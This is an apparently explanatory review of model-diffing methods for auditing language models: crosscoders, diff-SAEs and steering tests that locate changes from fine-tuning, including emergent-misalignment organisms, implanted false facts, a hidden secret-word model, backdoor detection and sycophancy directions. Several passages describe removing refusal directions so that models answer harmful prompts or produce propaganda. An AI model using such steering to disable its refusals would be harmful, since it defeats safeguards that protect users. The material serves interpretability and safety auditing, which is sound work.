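Jiralerspong and Bricken compared two real models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B. Their main DFC has 131,072 latents, with 5 per cent reserved for each model. The two models split text into tokens differently. For example, one may treat "1989" as a single token while the other splits it into "198" and "9". So the researchers matched the shortest stretches of text that agreed and took each model's activation at the last token of each stretch. This worked for 99.2 per cent of 1,000 sample texts.

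The DFC and a standard crosscoder each explained 81.7 per cent of the variance, but they differed in which politically relevant concepts appeared as exclusive. The table covers one run of the standard crosscoder and five of the DFC. Three of the DFC runs reserved 5 per cent per model, one reserved 3 per cent and one reserved 1 per cent.

| Exclusive concept | Model | Standard crosscoder | DFC |
|---|---|---|---|
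| Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Qwen | 1 of 1 | 5 of 5 |
| American exceptionalism | Llama | 0 of 1 | 4 of 5 |
| China's lending to poorer countries | Qwen | 0 of 1 | 3 of 5 |
| Political status of Hong Kong | Qwen | 0 of 1 | 2 of 5 |
| Taiwan's relations with China | Qwen | 0 of 1 | 2 of 5 |
| Origins of COVID-19 | Qwen | 0 of 1 | 1 of 5 |

Qwen normally refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, but it answers when the researchers suppress the first latent and produces propaganda when they amplify it. The standard crosscoder also found a version of this latent, but that version ranked only 1,898th by relative norm. An auditor who read only the top 1,310 latents, as many as the smallest DFC reserves for each model, would have missed it.

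A single standard crosscoder run is a poor baseline for the narrower concepts. The DFC found the Hong Kong latent in two runs out of five. A standard crosscoder with the same chance of finding it would miss it 60 per cent of the time, so its absence from one run is weak evidence that the DFC is better at finding it. One DFC run can also miss a concept, so an auditor should train several.

### Testing the reserved latents

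In a DFC, a decoder norm of zero is no evidence about the models, because the design fixes it at zero. The same crosscoder would reserve 6,553 "exclusive" latents for each model even if the two models were identical.

The two partitions for Llama and Qwen contain many of the same concepts. Each has latents for hacking, sexual content, violence, medical misinformation, psychological manipulation and attempts to bypass safety rules, and both models refuse similar requests on these subjects. The two partitions had 9,262 active, interpretable latents in total. Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model, flagged 602 of them as potentially important, most of them about general safety topics. In Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a summary for a wider audience, Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore call the method a screening tool and say that only a small fraction of its findings may matter.

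To measure exclusivity without relying on the crosscoder, they used a score based on steering:

1. Train a separate linear map that converts one model's activations into the other's.
2. Use the map to convert a latent's decoder vector.
3. Steer the first model with the original vector and the second with the converted one, at a range of strengths.
4. Ask Claude to rate how similarly the two models' answers change, from 1 (completely different) to 5 (nearly identical), and subtract the rating from 6.

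A latent scores 5 if its effect does not transfer at all and 1 if it transfers almost perfectly. Jiralerspong and Bricken took 500 latents from each category and kept those that were active and interpretable and that clearly affected the model's answers. The DFC's exclusive latents mostly scored near 5. The standard crosscoder's scores had two peaks, with many more latents at 1. The shared latents of the two designs had almost identical scores. If anything, the comparison favors the standard crosscoder, because its exclusive latents were the 500 with the most extreme norms for each model, while the DFC's were a random sample.

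A high score is still weak evidence that any one latent is exclusive to one model. Latents with a perfect 5 include ones for hiking trails, severe winter weather, installing software on Linux and the web framework Django. Both models can presumably represent all of these. A latent's effect may fail to transfer only because the linear map converts its direction badly.

One possible reason is that the printed conversion formula multiplies the decoder vector by a matrix and then adds a constant. The constant is appropriate for converting activations but not directions, because it cancels when one activation is subtracted from another. If the code includes it, every converted latent contains the same extra vector. In three of the paper's five worked examples, Qwen under strong steering starts repeating phrases about "the user", although the latents concern floating islands, question-and-answer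 dialogue and legal time limits. The shared vector could cause this, but Qwen might also break down this way under any strong steering. Either problem would raise the scores of both crosscoders, so the DFC's lead may be real even if many of its perfect scores are spurious.

Latent scaling is a simpler independent test for comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version, because researchers can fit a vector from one model directly to the other's activations.

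Another check is whether the DFC covers both models equally well. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) applies the same partitioning to two image models, DINO and CLIP, using small blocks of latents instead of single latents. The crosscoder had 4,096 shared blocks and 2,048 for each model. The researchers also trained a separate dictionary on each model and looked for that dictionary's blocks in the crosscoder by comparing when the blocks fired.

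| | DINO | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks of the model's own dictionary found in the crosscoder | 82% | 53% |
| Of those, in the shared partition | 26% | 62% |
| Of those, in the model's own partition | 73% | 33% |

Reserving equal space for CLIP and DINO did not produce equal coverage. CLIP's concepts may largely be a subset of DINO's or may be harder to recover, and the comparison cannot distinguish these explanations. Still, nearly half of CLIP's blocks had no match, and an analyst looking only at the crosscoder would not have known this.

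### Partitions after fine-tuning

Jiralerspong and Bricken report that the DFC can struggle to compare a base model with its fine-tuned version. Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) tested that case on a larger scale in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*. They trained 36 DFCs and 12 ordinary crosscoders, with different settings, to compare Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained through reinforcement learning to call external tools.

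The base model's reconstruction cannot use the reserved latents, so it should show none of the change if those latents contained all of it. To test this, the researchers replaced the base model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction of them and counted how often the model's answers named a suitable tool. The rate rose from zero to 6.1 per cent with a DFC and 8.9 per cent with an ordinary crosscoder. The gap between the two designs was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). Shared latents therefore carry at least part of the difference between the two models, even when exclusive latents have reserved space.

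Shportko and colleagues also penalised the reserved latents in half of the DFCs. With 5 per cent of the dictionary reserved for each model, this cut the tool-trained model's improvement from reconstruction from 34.8 to 25.8 percentage points. They conclude that the partition concentrates the most specific latents but does not isolate the capability. A reduction is plausible, but its size is uncertain because the improvement ranged from 7 to 64 points across individual crosscoders.

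The steering results show the benefit of that concentration. The table gives the best improvement in tool use, in percentage points, by number of steered latents.

| Latents steered | DFC, reserved latents | Ordinary crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0 | 47.5 |
| 2 | 65.0 | 57.5 |
| 5 | 47.5 | 57.5 |
| 33 | none available | 70.0 |

With only 40 prompts per setting, the confidence intervals in the first row overlap widely. Across all the settings the two designs shared, the average difference was close to zero. For this pair, the DFC may make the change easier to find with a single latent, but there is no sign that it captures more of the change.

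Shportko and colleagues also mapped the decoder vectors in two dimensions, where the DFC's three groups formed separate clusters and the ordinary crosscoder's did not. They take this as evidence that partitioning reorganises the latents' directions. But if the map used each latent's two decoder vectors joined together, the clusters would be expected. Latents reserved for different models have zeros in opposite halves of the joined vector, so their joined vectors are always at right angles.

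### Training on the difference as well

Kassem and colleagues address narrow fine-tuning, where the change may be so small that representing it barely improves the reconstruction. Their Delta-Crosscoder, from March 2026, sets aside 20 per cent of the dictionary for shared latents, which get a larger budget of active slots. It then adds a loss on the difference between the two models' activations:

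```
L_Δ  =  ‖ ( h_ft − h_base )  −  Σ_{j not shared} f_j ( d_j,ft − d_j,base ) ‖²
```

If the sum included all latents, the new loss would be the squared length of the difference between the two models' reconstruction errors (ignoring constants). Errors that are the same in both models would then add nothing. If both errors have length 1, for example, the reconstruction loss is 2 whichever way they point, but the new loss would be 0 if they point the same way and 4 if they point in opposite directions. The new loss therefore penalises the kind of error that hides a difference between the models. Its weight is only 0.005, because Kassem and colleagues found that larger values harmed the reconstruction.

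The paper leaves shared latents out of the sum, which it calls masking, so only non-shared latents can account for the difference. Masking matters only if the shared latents' decoder vectors can differ between the models, because shared latents with tied vectors contribute nothing to the difference anyway.

The third ingredient is text on which the models are likely to differ. Kassem and colleagues took 200,000 general prompts, had the base model answer half of them and the fine-tuned model the other half, and then ran every prompt with its answer through both models. This contrastive text made up about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens. Generating it does not require the fine-tuning data, which an auditor often lacks. The main runs included that data where it was available, but leaving it out in two of the test cases gave similar latents.

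Kassem and colleagues add that the two activations being subtracted need not come from matching text. It is still better to match them when reimplementing the method, because activations from different texts differ even when the models do not. This is why Fujisawa and Kondo's control with mismatched data produced so many false latents.

### Ten models with known changes

The test set consisted of ten "model organisms", models fine-tuned to have a known behaviour. Six show emergent misalignment, meaning that narrow training on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or extreme sports made them give harmful answers on other subjects. Two learned false facts from synthetic documents, one about baking cakes and one about a Kansas vote on abortion. One gives hints about a secret word, "gold", without revealing it. The last acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences.

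Kassem and colleagues tested the three top-ranked non-shared latents for each model organism. They counted the method as successful if they could confirm at least one of these latents both by steering with it and by reading the text that activated it most.

| Organisms | Delta-Crosscoder | Designated shared latents | BatchTopK, k = 200 | BatchTopK, k = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned Qwen (3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
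| Misaligned Llama (3) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False facts (2) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Secret word (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Preference for cats (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total (10) | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

(Another passage in the paper gives a total of 4 for BatchTopK with k = 200.)

This is the most direct evidence that BatchTopK crosscoders miss real differences, since the differences were known in advance. The type of behaviour does not fully explain the misses, because the baselines found the misalignment in Qwen but not in Llama. Allowing more active latents did not help. In the Qwen model trained on extreme sports, raising k from 200 to 400 increased the share of dead latents from 13 to 64 per cent.

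The paper reports the baselines' failures as false positive rates of 40 to 60 per cent, but they are misses. A false positive usually means a highly ranked latent that has no effect. The Delta-Crosscoder has quite a few of these, since in most organisms only the first of the three latents affected the behaviour, but they add little extra work when there are only three to check.

The latents it finds are not exclusive by any published cut-off. In a run without the fine-tuning data, the most extreme latent had a relative norm printed as 52.5, which must mean 0.525. That corresponds to a Δnorm of about 0.55, in the middle of the shared range. The base and fine-tuned decoder vectors typically had a cosine similarity of only about 0.2, so the two models' vectors differ much more in direction than in length. An analyst who applied a cut-off of 0.9 to this crosscoder would conclude that fine-tuning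 had changed nothing. (This assumes that the score is the fine-tuned model's share of the norms, the reverse of the printed formula.)

To check for false findings, Kassem and colleagues trained a Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. All the relative norms lay between 0.492 and 0.506, and no latent passed the tests. This is reassuring about the ranking, but the control is easy to pass because identical models produce identical activations, so the difference is always zero and nothing in the data pushes the two decoders apart. Two models fine-tuned on the same harmless data in a different order would be a harder and more realistic control.

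The paper also does not establish how much of the improvement comes from the loss on the difference and how much from the contrastive text. Its additional experiments remove the fine-tuning data and enlarge the dictionary, but do not remove either of these two components separately. Because the loss has such a small weight, the contrastive text could be responsible for much of the improvement.

The Activation Difference Lens, which uses no dictionary, did about as well as the Delta-Crosscoder. In the lens method, an AI agent examines the activation differences and questions the model repeatedly. Kassem and colleagues had a language model infer the purpose of each fine-tune from the Delta-Crosscoder's results, then compared the scores for these inferences, on a scale of 1 to 5, with the best published scores for the lens. The two methods scored similarly on misalignment and false facts, both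 scored perfectly on the secret word, and the lens scored higher on the preference for cats.

### An autoencoder for the chat model alone

*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, June 2025) used a simpler method, applying latent scaling to an autoencoder trained only on the Gemma chat model. Its latents don't have to represent two models at once, so shared concepts have no built-in advantage. The chat-specific latents, those with a scaling ratio ν of at most 0.3, fired about as often as shared ones, whereas in the crosscoder, chat-specific latents fired more often than shared ones.

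A disadvantage of training an autoencoder on the chat model alone is that its latents cannot separate old uses of a concept from new ones. In the earlier example of partial overlap, the autoencoder would normally learn one latent for all 80 tokens where the chat model has the concept. Because that latent's ratio is 0.75, the analyst would discard it as shared and miss the 20 new uses. A crosscoder can learn a separate latent for those uses. The autoencoder also has no latents for concepts that only the base model has.

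### An autoencoder for the difference

The team's other method, the diff-SAE, trains on the difference between the two models' activations. A concept with the same direction and strength in both models cancels out, so the whole dictionary is available for what changed. The diff-SAE minimises only the error in reconstructing this difference, whereas the Delta-Crosscoder gives that error a small weight among other terms in its loss.

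The dictionary alone does not show what kind of change a latent represents, but latent scaling can help identify it. The table shows the expected results of the fits for a single concept with the same direction in both models.

| Change | Strength in base, chat | Latent's activation | Base scale | Chat scale | ν |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Strengthened | 1, 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |
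| Removed | 1, 0 | 1, in the opposite direction | −1 | 0 | undefined |
| Unchanged | 1, 1 | 0 | no latent | no latent | none |

A diff-SAE latent can therefore have a high ratio and still mark a real change, as in the second row. A search for low ratios would miss a concept that fine-tuning removed, as in the third row, so that case needs separate handling.

The team compared the methods by how much of the KL gap each closes in the patching experiment.

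| Patch | Crosscoder | Diff-SAE | Diff-SAE with 2,304 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All latents | 60% | 88% | 82% |
| Latents with ν below 0.6 | 10–20% | about 60% | 55% |
| Latents with ν below 0.3 | 10–20% | about 40% | 37% |
| What the dictionary fails to reconstruct | 60% | 30% | not reported |

The autoencoder for the chat model alone also closed only 10 to 20 per cent with its low-ratio latents.

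The last column is a control for size. The full diff-SAE has many more latents with low ratios than the crosscoder, which could have explained its advantage, so the team also trained smaller versions. The smallest has 2,304 latents, the same as the number of activation dimensions, while the crosscoder has 73,728. It still closed much more of the gap than the crosscoder, so the advantage does not depend on having more latents.

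Even with this control, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the shared-latent bias. Both dictionaries have about 100 active latents per token, but the crosscoder uses them to describe everything in both models, while the diff-SAE uses all of them to describe the difference. This is still a good reason to prefer the diff-SAE for finding changes.

KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance from the chat model, so the diff-SAE's 88 per cent reduction corresponds to going only about 65 per cent of the way to that model, compared with about 37 per cent for the crosscoder. The diff-SAE explains 82 per cent of the variance in the activation difference, and the team suspects that some of the unexplained variance is noise with no effect on behaviour.

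These results come from one pair of models at one layer. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) makes a similar comparison on models with hidden triggers, but its crosscoder uses an L1 penalty, so the paper does not test the diff-SAE against a BatchTopK crosscoder.

### When a crosscoder is still the right choice

A diff-SAE is probably the better first tool for finding what changed between a base model and its fine-tuned version. The choice is different when the models don't share a coordinate system, or when the analyst also needs to know what the models have in common.

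| Method | Works across architectures | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK crosscoder | Yes | Weak or rare differences |
| DFC | Yes | A measured number of exclusive latents |
| Delta-Crosscoder | No | Simplicity: it needs answers from both models and several extra settings |
| Chat-model autoencoder with latent scaling | No | New uses of old concepts, and concepts only the base model has |
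| Diff-SAE | No | Everything that the models have in common |

The three methods that do not work across architectures all compare directions or activations in the two models directly. This fails even when the models have the same number of dimensions. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B both have 4,096, so subtracting one model's activations from the other's causes no error, but the result is meaningless because dimension 12 in one model is unrelated to dimension 12 in the other. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning a separate decoder for each model.

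The crosscoder's shared latents can also translate directions between models. Jiralerspong and Bricken started with a direction that makes Llama sycophantic (excessively flattering and agreeable), which they had found without the crosscoder. They picked the ten shared latents whose Llama decoder vectors were most similar to it and averaged the corresponding Qwen vectors, weighted by similarity. Steering Qwen with this average made it sycophantic in much the same way, although no single latent had a cosine similarity above 0.38 with the original direction. A diff-SAE can't translate directions this way because it has no paired decoder vectors.

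## Whether a surviving latent is a new concept

A latent that passes the scaling test may represent a concept that fine-tuning created, or one that the base model already had but that the chat model now uses on inputs where the base model does not. The label "chat-specific" covers both cases. An auditor needs to know which one applies, because a concept that already exists in the base model could also appear in other models built from it.

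### Two changes with the same scaling ratio

Suppose a latent for declining a request fires with activation 1 on 100 tokens, all in harmful user requests. One base model lacks the concept. Another represents it at full strength on 1,000 tokens of fiction in which a character declines a request, but never on the harmful user requests.

| | Base model without the concept | Base model that uses it in fiction |
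|---|---|---|
| Base strength on the latent's 100 tokens | 0 | 0 |
| Base strength on the 1,000 fiction tokens | 0 | 1 |
| Chat scale | 1 | 1 |
| Base scale | 0 | 0 |
| ν | 0 | 0 |

Latent scaling gives the same result for both cases because it uses only the tokens where the latent fires. The reconstruction and error ratios have the same limitation. A base-only latent with the same direction sometimes reveals the second case, but other latents may cover the fiction instead.

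The crosscoder has no mechanism for distinguishing new latents from existing ones whose activation patterns have shifted. Minder and colleagues call this a significant limitation and leave it as an open challenge. They also note that earlier studies mostly suggest that fine-tuning repurposes existing capabilities, but that conclusive evidence "remains elusive".

A partial remedy is to look for the latent's direction in the base model on all the available text, including tokens where the latent is silent:

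```
p_i  =  d · ( h_base,i − average h_base )  /  ‖d‖²
```

In the second base model, p reaches about 1 on the fiction tokens. Someone still has to read the passages with the highest p, because an unrelated concept with a strength of 5 and a cosine similarity of 0.2 to the direction would also give p = 1. The search also fails if the text contains no fiction.

### The tied crosscoder

A variant called the tied crosscoder, which *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* lists among the tools for model diffing, builds the distinction into the dictionary. It replaces each latent with a group of three that use the same pair of decoder vectors:

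```
ĥ_base  =  Σ_j ( f_j,shared + f_j,base ) d_j,base
ĥ_chat  =  Σ_j ( f_j,shared + f_j,chat ) d_j,chat
```

Each of the three latents has its own encoder weights. Ideally, the shared latent fires when both models use the concept, and one of the exclusive latents fires when only one model does. In the earlier example of partial overlap, a single group could cover all 100 tokens, with the shared latent firing on 60 and each exclusive latent on 20. An L1 penalty alone would not favour the shared latent over the two exclusive latents firing together, so a weight η greater than 1 increases the penalty on the exclusive latents.

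The developers trained a tied crosscoder with 16,384 groups and η set to 2 on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using 250 million tokens of web text and chatbot conversations. For each group, they divided the number of times the chat latent fired by the number of times the shared latent fired. This ratio is 0 for a concept that the chat model never uses alone and has no upper limit for one that only the chat model has.

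Many of the groups with the highest ratios concerned chat behaviour, such as detecting instructions or refusing. Group 10615, for refusals, had a ratio of about 0.2, so on about one in six of the tokens where the chat model used the concept, the base model did not. Its base latent fired most strongly on refusals in web text. In group 14643, the chat latent fired on refusals, while the base latent fired on legal and medical disclaimers. The developers suggest that the chat model combines several kinds of refusal from the base model.

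The developers found no entirely new chat concept, since the shared latent always fired on more tokens than the chat latent. This is weak evidence that none exists, because a higher η also makes the crosscoder more likely to merge different concepts into one group. They suspect that a lower value might reveal new ones. Refusals and disclaimers, for example, could be one reused concept or two concepts that training merged.

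### Old concepts in a new combination

The same developers also fine-tuned Gemma to complete sentences that end in "blue" or "green". One version learned the correct colours, and the other learned the wrong one half the time. A standard crosscoder trained on both versions produced an exclusive latent for each. Both latents promoted both colours, and their decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.97. Both versions had concepts of the two colours, and only the association between them differed.

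Such a combination is a third possibility, and it can lower the scaling ratio too. Suppose the chat model activates n old concepts together, each with strength 1 and at right angles to the others, while the base model activates only one of them on any token. A latent that points along their sum has a ratio of

```
ν  =  1 / n
```

The ratio is 0.5 with two concepts and 0.2 with five, so a latent built entirely from old concepts can look as specific as a new one.

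### Base dictionaries on chat activations

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, instead trained sparse autoencoders only on base models and tested them on the chat versions. If chat-tuning mostly reuses concepts, a dictionary of base-model concepts should be almost enough to describe the chat model's activations. They tested six model pairs from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths each. Every autoencoder had 65,536 latents, with 100 active per token.

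| Change | Effect on unexplained variance |
|---|---|
| From pretraining text to chat text, base model | about 5% more |
| From the base model to the chat model, chat text | a further 2–3% |
| Both together | 7–8% more |
| Compared with autoencoders trained on the chat models | about 9% more |

Changing the text thus worsens reconstruction more than changing the model does. But good reconstruction doesn't rule out new concepts. If the 2–3 per cent figure is in percentage points, more than 20 new concepts could be active on every token, each contributing 3 per cent of the activation's length, because each would account for only about 0.1 per cent of the variance.

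Galichin and colleagues propose that existing latents "drift", firing in different contexts or with different strengths after fine-tuning. To test this, they ran the same text through both models and kept the tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, typically 13 to 17 per cent of them. Between 10 and 50 per cent of the latents active in either model were active in both, which means that the models shared 18 to 67 of their 100 active latents each. Some of this turnover may come from the TopK rule, since a small change in activations can swap latents near the cut-off. Measuring the overlap after a small random change to the activations would show how much.

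Their other measure divides the autoencoder's squared error on the chat activations by the squared distance between the two models' activations. It ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, which they take as evidence that base latents capture patterns specific to the chat model. But the choice of tokens makes a value below 1 likely. For vectors of equal length, a cosine similarity of 0.9 already means a squared distance of 20 per cent of the squared length. An autoencoder whose squared error is 12 per cent of the squared length would score at most 0.6.

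### The refusal test

The study's more informative part concerns refusal in Gemma 2 2B. Earlier work had found a "refusal direction" in chat models, the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Adding this direction to a model's activations makes the model refuse, and removing it prevents refusals. Galichin and colleagues ran the same base autoencoder on both models. For each model, they picked the latents that responded most to harmful requests compared with harmless ones, then combined those latents' decoder vectors to match the chat model's refusal direction as closely as possible.

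| Latents picked | Cosine similarity, picked from the chat model | Cosine similarity, picked from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 64 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

Only five of the 64 latents were the same in both selections. In the causal test, Galichin and colleagues removed each combined direction from the chat model while it answered 100 harmful prompts. With the 64 latents picked from the chat model, the share of safe answers fell from 1.0 to about 0.1, as low as with the true refusal direction. With those picked from the base model, it fell only to about 0.7. Adding the direction from the chat-model selection made the chat model refuse about half of 100 harmless prompts, compared with less than 5 per cent for the direction from the base-model selection.

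This is good evidence that refusal in the chat model depends partly on directions from the base dictionary. But a cosine similarity of 0.51 accounts for only 26 per cent of the refusal direction's squared length. The rest could be new, or it could lie in base concepts that the selection or the dictionary missed. Also, one model's prompts used the chat template and the other's used a plain line break, so some of the drift may come from the format. The intervention changed only the chat model, so it doesn't test what the base model can do with these latents.

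A missing latent would not show that a model lacks the concept either. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* reports that autoencoders trained on web text failed to find a sparse, interpretable version of the refusal direction in Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, even though the model has that direction. The paper proposes training on chat data to solve this. Latents can also be missing by chance. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that two autoencoders with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B that differed only in their random seed shared just 30 per cent of their features.

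### Steering the base model

A more direct check is to add the latent's chat decoder vector to the base model's activations and see whether the chat behaviour appears. The analyst should try several strengths and compare the results with those from random vectors of the same length. A positive result shows that the base model's later layers can turn the direction into the behaviour, but the earlier layers may still never produce that direction on ordinary text.

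Kassem and colleagues ran this check on the latents from their Delta-Crosscoder. Steering the starting model with these latents produced harmful advice, refusals and the implanted false facts. For the cat preference, steering produced only more talk about animals in general. They interpret a positive result for misalignment as evidence of a "latent capability" that the starting model has but does not normally express.

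The false facts show why this interpretation needs care. The starting model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but agreed when steered. Fine-tuning had introduced that belief, so the starting model is unlikely to have held it. The direction more likely combines ordinary concepts that the starting model can already use, such as baking and high temperatures. Some of these starting models were also chat models, so their ability to refuse is unsurprising.

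Refusal in true base models is a stronger case for reuse. The base versions of Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and LLaMA 1 7B refused 48 per cent of harmful requests on average, and their chat versions refused 90 per cent. Steering the base models with a refusal direction raised their refusal rate above 88 per cent. Removing the direction almost eliminated refusals in the Gemma and Qwen base models but made little difference in LLaMA 1.

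Newer base models may have learned to refuse from chatbot transcripts in their training data. But LLaMA 1's training data predates ChatGPT, and *base llms refuse too* reports that Pythia 12B, trained on the Pile, refuses 13 per cent of harmful requests.

### When steering fails

A negative result does not prove that the direction is new. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking, where a reasoning model abandons one approach and tries another. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version that DeepSeek fine-tuned for reasoning. They ran both models on the same reasoning texts and computed a direction in each from the activations shortly before a backtrack.

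The directions from the base model and the reasoning model had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. The base model's direction made the reasoning model backtrack about as well as the reasoning model's own direction did, but neither made the base model backtrack. Ward and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning connected an existing representation to a new behaviour. They also found the direction active in many other contexts, so it may represent something more general than backtracking.

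Whether the base model produces a direction and whether it can act on it are therefore separate questions:

| | Steering the base model works | Steering the base model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Base model produces the direction on some text | Existing concept and behaviour, such as refusal in Gemma 2 9B | Existing concept with a new use, such as backtracking |
| No sign of the direction in the base model | The base model can act on it but may never produce it | Candidate for a new concept |

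Which outcome is most common may depend on the type of fine-tuning. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) built hybrids in which a base model writes the text and a reasoning model determines when to steer it. The steering used 5 to 15 vectors for reasoning steps, which they optimised in the base model. The hybrids closed about 76 per cent of the gap in mathematics scores between the base and reasoning models when the reasoning model had been trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11 per cent when it had learned by imitating a stronger model's reasoning.

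The clearest comparison uses Qwen2.5-32B as the base model for both reinforcement learning and imitation. On one set of mathematics problems, the base model scored 61 per cent, and the two reasoning models scored 96 and 98 per cent. The hybrid scored 82 per cent for reinforcement learning and 66 per cent for imitation. In two of the reinforcement-learning pairs, random vectors of the same length made the base model worse, so the vectors' particular directions matter.

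Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while imitation adds new ones. They acknowledge that low recovery could also mean their optimisation failed to find the right vectors. The hybrid recovered almost nothing for the Llama pair that Ward and colleagues studied. The two results are compatible if imitation trained the model to use old representations in new ways.

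### Which wording the tests support

The better default assumption is that chat-tuning and reinforcement learning reuse the base model's concepts, though some of the evidence comes from methods whose design favours that conclusion. An autoencoder trained on the base model can describe a chat model only in terms of base concepts, and the tied crosscoder's penalty encourages shared latents. The evidence for new concepts is mostly failures to find or induce something in the base model, and each failure has other possible causes.

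For a single latent, the wording should match the tests behind it:

| Result | Wording that it supports |
|---|---|
| Δnorm of 0.9 or more | The crosscoder uses this latent mainly to reconstruct the chat model |
| Low νr and νε as well | The base model makes little use of this direction on the text where the latent fires |
| Matching passages elsewhere in the base model | Fine-tuning changed when the model uses this concept |
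| No matching passages | A search of this text found no use of the direction in the base model |
| Steering the base model works | The base model can turn this direction into the behaviour |
| Steering the base model fails | The base model did not respond to this direction at the strengths tried |

*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* also describes changes in features without implying that the concepts are new. It calls some features "preferentially reconstructed through model-exclusive decoders" and sorts shared features by whether the aligned model preserves, amplifies, attenuates or redirects the base model's direction.

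No row in the table justifies calling a latent a "new concept", because the base model may represent the same concept in another direction. Knowing the training data can strengthen the case, for example when developers implant a false fact that the base model has been shown to reject. Even then, the new belief may be made up of concepts the base model already had.
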